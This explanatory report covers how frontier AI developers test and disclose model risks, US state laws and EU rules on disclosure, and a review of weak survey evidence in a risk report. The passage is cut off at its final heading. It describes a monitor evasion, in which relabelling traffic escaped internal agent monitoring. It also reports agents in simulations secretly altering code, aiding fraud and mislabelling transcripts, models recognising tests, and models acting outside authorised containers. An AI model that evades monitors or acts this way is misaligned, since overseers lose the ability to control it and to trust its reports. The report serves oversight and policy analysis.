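# Public disclosure and democratic oversight of AI risk assessments and model testing

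## What AI developers test, what they write down and who sees it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and judge how much risk the models pose. They publish part of what they find, but keep much of the detail private and largely decide for themselves how much to disclose. Public disclosure of AI risk assessments means letting outsiders read more of the tests and the reasoning. Democratic oversight means giving elected bodies, regulators or citizens some say over what happens next.

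In September 2023, an AI company published the first policy for testing its models for risks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such a policy, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that also tests frontier models.

### The tests

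An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluations of dangerous abilities most often test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, automate cyberattacks or do AI research at the level of a human expert. The ability to do AI research matters because a model that speeds up AI development could bring the other dangers on faster. To measure this ability, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 very hard software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. It did so well that METR would have needed harder tasks to set an upper limit on its ability. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgement on past trends and a little information from Anthropic as well as on the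 test.

Other evaluations test the safeguards, the measures meant to keep a dangerous ability from causing harm. A typical safeguard is a classifier, a program that screens conversations for requests about weapons, and testers try to get past it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system with which Anthropic monitors the AI agents working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the flaws this exposed. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting changed the label, so the traffic was no longer monitored.

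Tests of behaviour differ from tests of ability, because a model may be able to do something and never do it. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed frontier models in high-stakes simulations as autonomous agents. Some agents secretly changed code. Others helped users commit fraud, or mislabelled transcripts in a way that shaped what happened later. Nobody was harmed because the scenarios were staged, but staging also weakens such tests, since a model that can tell it is in a test may behave differently outside one.

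### From a score to a judgement

None of these results is yet a statement about risk. A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement, drawing on evaluations and other evidence, of how likely and how severe the harm from a model is. The assessor starts from a threat model, a specific route by which the AI model could lead to harm, and works along it. What would an attacker need? Do the tests suggest that the model supplies it? Which safeguards are in the way, how often do they fail, and how much risk is left? In METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, a company that finds the remaining risk unacceptable adds safeguards and assesses again. (Who should decide what is acceptable is a separate question, and a political one.)

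Tests answer only some of these questions, so developers rely on assumptions for the rest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses at length misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its makers did not intend. The first of the eight numbered claims in its argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to get around the company's oversight unnoticed. The claim matters because a clean monitoring record would prove very little if a model could hide its misbehaviour. Anthropic concedes in its list of limitations that the claim may be wrong, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

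Such assumptions do fail. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and revised a past rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result.

Competent people can also read the same evidence and disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning line for automated research. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", its senior staff argued both for and against the change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

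### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do about the results. Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's version, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful" help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Neither company gives a number for these thresholds, so people can disagree about whether a particular score reaches them.

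When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards. A risk report appears on a schedule instead of with a release, and gives the developer's argument for how much risk its models pose, given both their abilities and the safeguards. Anthropic issued its first risk report under its current policy in February 2026 and has promised one every three to six months.

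Risk reports often exist in two versions, a full one and a redacted one with passages removed for a wider audience. Anthropic's stated reasons for redacting include legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, and it has committed to disclosing that each redaction exists.

### One result and its readers

A hypothetical trial shows what happens to a finding as people pass it on. A developer wants to know whether a new model helps beginners with dangerous biology. It recruits 40 volunteers with some undergraduate biology and asks each to write a plan for producing a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Twenty use the model with its safeguards off, and twenty have only a search engine. On average, the model group gets 60% of the critical steps right and the search group 40%, a gap of 20 percentage points. With so few volunteers, the true gap could plausibly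 be between 4 and 36 points. Before the trial, the developer had set its threshold at a gap of 30 points.

The **testing team** knows all this. It also knows that two graders disagreed about nine of the plans, and that a software fault cut the model off halfway through three sessions, which probably lowered its group's score.

**Management** reads a draft that puts the gap at 20 points, under the threshold, and rates the risk as low with the safeguards on. The draft gives the range of 4 to 36 only in an appendix and leaves out the software fault. Companies have procedures for passing doubts up to senior leaders. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then make the decision. They pass the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term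 Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, but this procedure passes on only the doubts that somebody wrote down.

A **third-party evaluator**, an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its risk assessments, might receive the average scores and some time with the model. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from information that Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR could also query the model remotely for ten business days, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. An evaluator with this access could ask the model its own biology questions, but it could not find the software fault unless someone mentioned it. Some evaluators get more information. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages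 missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

A **government office** depends on the document the developer sends it. METR's template, which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, has the company give the EU's AI Office a model report covering its risk assessment and safeguards. If the office in the invented case received only a summary, officials might learn that the company tested for biological risk, that the result fell below the threshold and that safeguards are in place, but they could not tell whether the result was 20 points below the threshold or 2.

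A **legislature** often has to ask for information, and the company chooses how to answer. In August 2026 Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic about cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. One of those questions was how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic also assured him that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incidents. Casar called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate while you withhold the logs".

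The **public**, finally, reads that the risk is low, but not that the plausible range ran past the threshold, which was the most important fact. Something close to this happened in August 2026, when Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public sentence accurately stated the best estimate, but it would still have left a reader more certain than the company was.

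This can happen without anyone lying, because executives want something short, lawyers worry about revealing secrets, and a single word is easier to report than a range.

### What a disclosure rule has to settle

Any disclosure rule, whether a company adopts it or a parliament passes it, has to specify who receives the information, when, and in how much detail.

A developer can show different amounts of a risk report to different audiences. Anthropic promises the unredacted report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to all staff with regular clearance. Any outside reviewers it engages under its policy are to see nearly everything, and the public gets the redacted text. A rule could add a regulator, a parliamentary committee or a panel of independent scientists, with any level of access from the redacted text to the full report.

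The timing of disclosure determines what readers can do with it. Disclosure before release leaves them time to object or ask for another test. At release, they can still decide whether to use the model, but the company has already decided to release it. Models that a company uses only internally are harder to cover, because a rule tied to release may never apply to them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had such a model, "Model 2", which appeared to be stronger than its best released model and which it had no plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders learned about it because risk reports can cover internal models. Anthropic also undertakes to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than any it has already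 analysed publicly. The 30 days run from the company's own determination, and test results may exist long before that. Under METR's template, for example, developers run lighter evaluations throughout training, such as each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of detail for outside reviews: the evaluator can publish nothing, only a statement that a review took place, a summary of the findings, or a detailed report with the supporting evidence and reasoning. They favour detailed reports at least every quarter, because readers cannot check the conclusions from a summary. A report's nominal level of detail can be misleading if the developer controls the final text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes its main conclusions about risk public, but Anthropic redacted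 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a different review that autumn, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had a right of veto over the whole text but removed nothing.

### Disclosure, oversight and deliberation

Disclosure means people can learn what a developer found. Oversight means someone can demand answers and impose consequences if those answers are bad or missing. Deliberation means people hear the evidence, exchange reasons, weigh the risk against the benefits and decide.

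Any one of these can easily exist without the others. A company can publish a 186-page risk report while nobody outside has the power to make it change its plans. An inspector with confidential access and the authority to halt a release would be exercising oversight, even if the public never saw the findings. Casar's exchange with Anthropic fell short on both disclosure and oversight. He could ask for the logs and set a deadline, but his letter named no penalty for missing it.

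Deliberation already takes place, but mostly among a small number of people. Anthropic's own policy requires it to explain in each risk report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decisions on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company develops or releases next. The board and the trust must also approve the report when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

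## What the law makes developers publish and lets them withhold

Developers began publishing safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily, and since 2025 legislators have required part of this practice by law. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in stages between then and January 2028. The US Congress has passed no comparable law. In the European Union, developers have worked under the AI Act and a code of practice since August 2025.

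The three state laws share most of their wording, so a close reading of California's, the oldest, covers much of the other two.

### Whom SB 53 covers, and for which risks

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Most duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company over the computing threshold must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, but it does not have to publish anything about its risk assessments.

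The assessments in question concern "catastrophic risk", and the definition is narrow. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
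- with no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer's tests for smaller harms, such as a chatbot's effect on a suicidal user, fall outside the law.

### What a large developer must publish

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models internally. For each topic, the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" the matter. The statute itself sets no threshold and prescribes no test. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, classes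 the requirement on outside evaluators as a "self-described policy commitment" and contrasts it with a duty to undergo an audit.

Once a company has published a commitment, it can be fined up to $1 million for breaking it, as Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff. The company can still change the commitment, but if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also review the framework at least once a year.

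Frontier developers must also publish a second document, the transparency report, by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Every report must give the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions, along with a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

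The list of required contents does not include sample sizes, margins of error or faults in the test, so a summary could leave readers unaware of how uncertain a result is. In the invented biology trial, the average result was under the developer's threshold, but the plausible range extended above it. The developer could write only that it tested whether the model helps beginners with dangerous biology and that the result was below its threshold.

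A developer also may not make a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk, and a confident summary of an unreliable result could arguably mislead. But the rule exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A manager who had never heard about the software fault in the trial would have a decent claim to that exemption.

### What goes to the state in confidence

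Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party. A company therefore doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, which matters for unreleased models like Anthropic's "Model 2". Large developers must instead send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-response agency, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

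Developers also have to tell the office about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. The initial report can be brief. It includes the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

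Many alarming events would not be reportable. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the definition of such a risk sets a high threshold. The remaining category requires no victims, but the model must deceive its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), mentions models that have gained unauthorised access to external databases. Without casualties, such a break-in would normally be reportable only if it also involved this kind of deception.

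The public cannot obtain incident reports, internal-use summaries or whistleblower reports through records requests, because they are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The legislature's stated reason is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report of anonymised and aggregated information about incidents.

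Legislators may get more than the annual report. The attorney general and the office may send individual incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. That provision does not include internal-use summaries, so SB 53 gives a state senator no clear way to get the one document the state holds on how risky a company considers its unreleased models.

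### Redaction and omission

When a developer publishes a document under SB 53, it may remove whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the missing text for five years. A reader should at least be able to find out that the company removed, say, details of a biology test for the sake of public safety. (How far "trade secrets" stretches, and whether the Constitution limits compelled disclosure, are disputes of their own.)

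SB 53 does not require developers to get outside approval for redactions or to send the state the full text. An official who suspects that a company has removed too much therefore starts with the same redacted version as the public.

Summaries are probably a bigger problem than redaction. The duty to explain applies when a developer removes information from a document, but SB 53 mostly requires summaries. A developer that writes a two-line summary of a forty-page assessment has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to justify what it left out. In the invented trial, the software fault would never have been in the published text, so its omission would leave no visible gap.

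### Employees and penalties

Whistleblower law matters because when a developer withholds a fault found in testing, someone on the testing team still knows about it. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" for disclosing such information, or to prevent the disclosure by contract. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals either a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists.

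Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and report to officers and directors every quarter. In court, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Employees outside the risk teams still have some protection. Kodama and Chen explain that California's general whistleblower law covers anyone in the state who reports a breach of SB 53, including a false statement about risk or a violation of the company's own framework. An engineer outside those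 teams who sees a serious danger but no breach of any law has less protection. This could easily happen, because SB 53 mainly regulates what developers write down and publish, so a company could comply fully while taking a grave risk.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Only the attorney general can bring the case. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

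### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final text of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final changes brought the act closer to California's law. The two laws have nearly identical provisions on the published framework, the report at release, the grounds for redaction and the exemption from public-records requests.

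Where New York's law differs from California's, it mostly gives the state more power over developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. They need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. That office may share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies, which California's law does not expressly allow. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. However, the act has no whistleblower section.

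The most important difference for disclosure may be that the New York office can make rules to implement the act, and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would serve safety and transparency. If the public summaries contain too little, New York could try to require more disclosure without passing a new statute.

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all the material reasonably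 necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies or notes.

The auditor has to state whether the company substantially complied with the act's publication and framework rules, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The audit does not cover whether the model is safe enough to release. In the biology trial, if the company had promised sound testing in its framework, the auditor would have a reason to check the trial and might well discover that management left the software fault out of its draft. But a company that faithfully followed a weak framework would pass the audit.

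Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask for access to the report, they again receive a redacted version. The auditor is therefore the only outsider entitled under the act to see the full record, and has probably promised to keep it confidential.

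Finding auditors may also be hard. Latham & Watkins expects the pool to be small at first, because financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence.

### The European Union

According to Kodama and Chen, the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models on the European market at 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American figure, though the EU's AI Office can grant waivers. The code of practice describes one way to comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other means and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

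Signatories give the AI Office their full model reports. The code calls for a public summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and lets companies remove material that would undermine their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. In California, by contrast, developers must publish a summary when they release a model, and the state receives little more about a released model than the public does.

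The code is also more demanding about testing and incidents. Developers should use independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an existing one. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release, twice what METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the AI Office within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. Companies must then follow up with a root cause analysis, which California does not require. Whistleblowers can write to the AI Office through an online tool, and since August 2026 employees with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation.

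| Law | What the public receives | What the regulator receives | What no rule sends outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The safety framework; at release, summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public documents, summaries of internal-use assessments, and incident reports within 15 days | Full assessments, underlying test results and redacted passages |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California, with a more detailed framework | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours, plus ownership and contact details | As in California, unless the new office adopts rules that require more |
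| Illinois, SB 315 (in stages, 2027–2028) | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the annual audit | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours, plus the redacted audit report | Full assessments and redacted passages, except what the auditor sees in confidence |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The full model report, and incident reports with an analysis of causes | Internal material that the model report leaves out and the AI Office does not request |

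### The laws in operation

California's law has the longest record, but outsiders can see little of it beyond the frameworks and system cards. They cannot see how many incidents developers have reported, what the internal-use summaries contain or how the Office of Emergency Services has responded, and the first annual report is not due until January 2027. An outsider can compare a company's conduct with its published framework and urge the attorney general to act, but the evidence needed to settle the complaint is usually inside the company or in a confidential file.

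New York is still setting up the offices that will oversee AI developers. In September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect, the state's AI oversight office had just hired its first full-time employee (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). By then the oversight office had opened registration for large developers, who have until January 1 to sign up. Small state offices could also share what they learn. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

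*Trust but Verify*, by Singer and colleagues, offers guidance to officials who have to put such laws into practice. It starts from the dilemma that a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. Open questions include which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

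The report's contributors recommend that California strengthen the supply of competent evaluators, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. The first recommendation is needed because SB 53 relies much more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to inspect a company, demand the data behind a summary or order a new test. The second makes sense because the law defines incidents narrowly. The contributors have varied experience with these institutions, and some now have a stake in them, as one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

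*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state laws and is more favourable to the current approach. It argues that legislators should begin with mandatory transparency because AI develops too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. That is a fair reason to let developers choose their own tests, but a weaker reason to let them summarise the results so briefly, since a duty to state the sample size and margin of error would not go out of date with each new model.

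*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. It also reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### Federal law and the power to stop a release

None of the three state laws lets officials stop a release because a model is too dangerous. If a developer honestly reported that its new model had crossed a dangerous threshold and that its safeguards were weak, these laws would not let the state block the release as long as the developer's own framework allowed it. New York and Illinois do forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement, but that document lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing it is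 $1,000 a day.

Critics of SB 53 argue that this kind of disclosure does too little. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the legislature weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away provisions on safety and liability. In *RTFB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) backs a new California bill, AB 1, because he says it would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". He also supports a much more aggressive bill, SB 27, which would limit the computing power that companies devote to AI research, delay the use of new models for that research, and possibly cap how far capabilities may advance. He writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively, but he now considers the risk worth taking because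 AI could start improving itself within a year.

The power to block releases is separate from the rules on what companies must publish. Government evaluators working inside a company could learn about the fault in the biology trial, and an approval process could force the company to repeat the test, but both could happen in confidence. Voters would know that the regulator had approved the model, which is more than they know now, but they would be no better able to judge whether the approval was sound. For that they would still need publication rules, and a new law could easily strengthen the regulator while leaving those rules as weak as California's.

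Congress could override state disclosure laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, not yet formally introduced, of a Great American AI Act. The act would create a federal framework and, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Depending on how courts read that phrase, the override might cover parts of SB 53 and similar state laws.

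The criticism that disclosure does too little is stronger against the American laws than the European one. Article 93 of the AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the full model report gives officials some evidence on which to do so. The American states are short of both power and evidence, and an agency that receives a two-line summary could hardly use a power to block a model responsibly even if it had one. Defenders of SB 53 can therefore argue that better evidence has to come first, but that argument works only if the law produces the evidence. A duty to publish summaries, with no duty to show the data to anyone, will produce it slowly.

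## What is published now, and whether it supports the conclusions drawn

Some developers publish nothing about the risks of a new model, while Anthropic's risk reports are more than a hundred pages long. Several groups have tried to measure disclosure across the industry, and their counts and grades give a rough idea of how much companies publish. It is harder to tell whether a published document justifies its conclusion, and few outsiders have tested this in detail.

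### How much companies publish

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, the researchers could match published safety results to only 31 specific models. For nine of those, the results were available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

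The percentage probably makes matters look somewhat worse than they are. The count starts in 2021, two years before the first safety framework, and a minor variant counts as much as a flagship model. Companies may have run tests and kept the results private. SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese releases, so its figure can't be used to measure how far Chinese companies lag behind American ones. The absolute number is harder to excuse, because nine results published by launch is an average of one per company in more than five years.

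The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI developers from different countries. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence from public documents and a survey up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

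| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- |

The risk assessment grade covers the tests themselves, including how hard each company tried to draw out dangerous abilities and whether outsiders tested the model before release. No company got better than a C+ on risk assessment, and none got a higher grade on it than on sharing information.

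The scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader cannot tell whether the panel agreed on a C+ or averaged an A with a D. "Information sharing" also covers things other than test results, such as a company's stance on safety laws and whether it answered the institute's survey. The four companies that did not answer, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, have the four lowest overall scores. Their safety work may well be poor, but it is hard to tell how much of their low scores is due to not answering the survey.

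The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores AI developers out of 100 only on what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The questions changed between editions, and part of the fall may be because they got harder. They also cover training data, computing power and how people use the models, so a company could score well and still test its models badly.

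Safety frameworks also score poorly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

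Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition, so readers cannot tell which test result should have stopped the company.

This scoring is easier to check than the institute's, because the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of its 780 scores. But the team scored what companies promised, which may differ from what they do, and it assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The criteria are also partly the team's own, since they come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the scorers. Companies have since rewritten their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute credits five of them with fuller versions, but finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges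 to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold.

### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

Someone has to go through a risk report claim by claim and ask for the data to find out whether its argument holds. METR did this for one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section argued that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

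Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer measure its limits. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

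Five of the 16 employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other eleven, to clarify what they meant. It then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". It said the five had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no, as METR noted in the summary of its original review. The reviewers saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. They worried, however, that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

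The survey's wording leaned in the same direction. Staff read at the start that their answers were a main input on whether a stricter tier of safeguards applied, and the table with the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's trials with software developers had also led it to doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

The argument had gaps that a better survey would not have filled. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, including dangerous ones such as weapons research, without showing that automation would pose risks in AI research first. Anthropic also ruled out only full automation. METR pointed out that AI progress could still speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments and humans just chose the direction.

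METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because its own tests of the model supported Anthropic's conclusion, and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field. This kind of public record doesn't exist when a model is first released, and it never exists for a model used only inside the company.

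The survey would have been easy to improve. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely" with a probability below 1%, asking more people, using neutral wording and describing how much access each participant had to the model. It also suggested tracking measures that do not depend on opinion, such as spending on AI research. METR issued an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer, but it recommends reading the original review, which assesses the report as Anthropic first published it.

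### The factor of two

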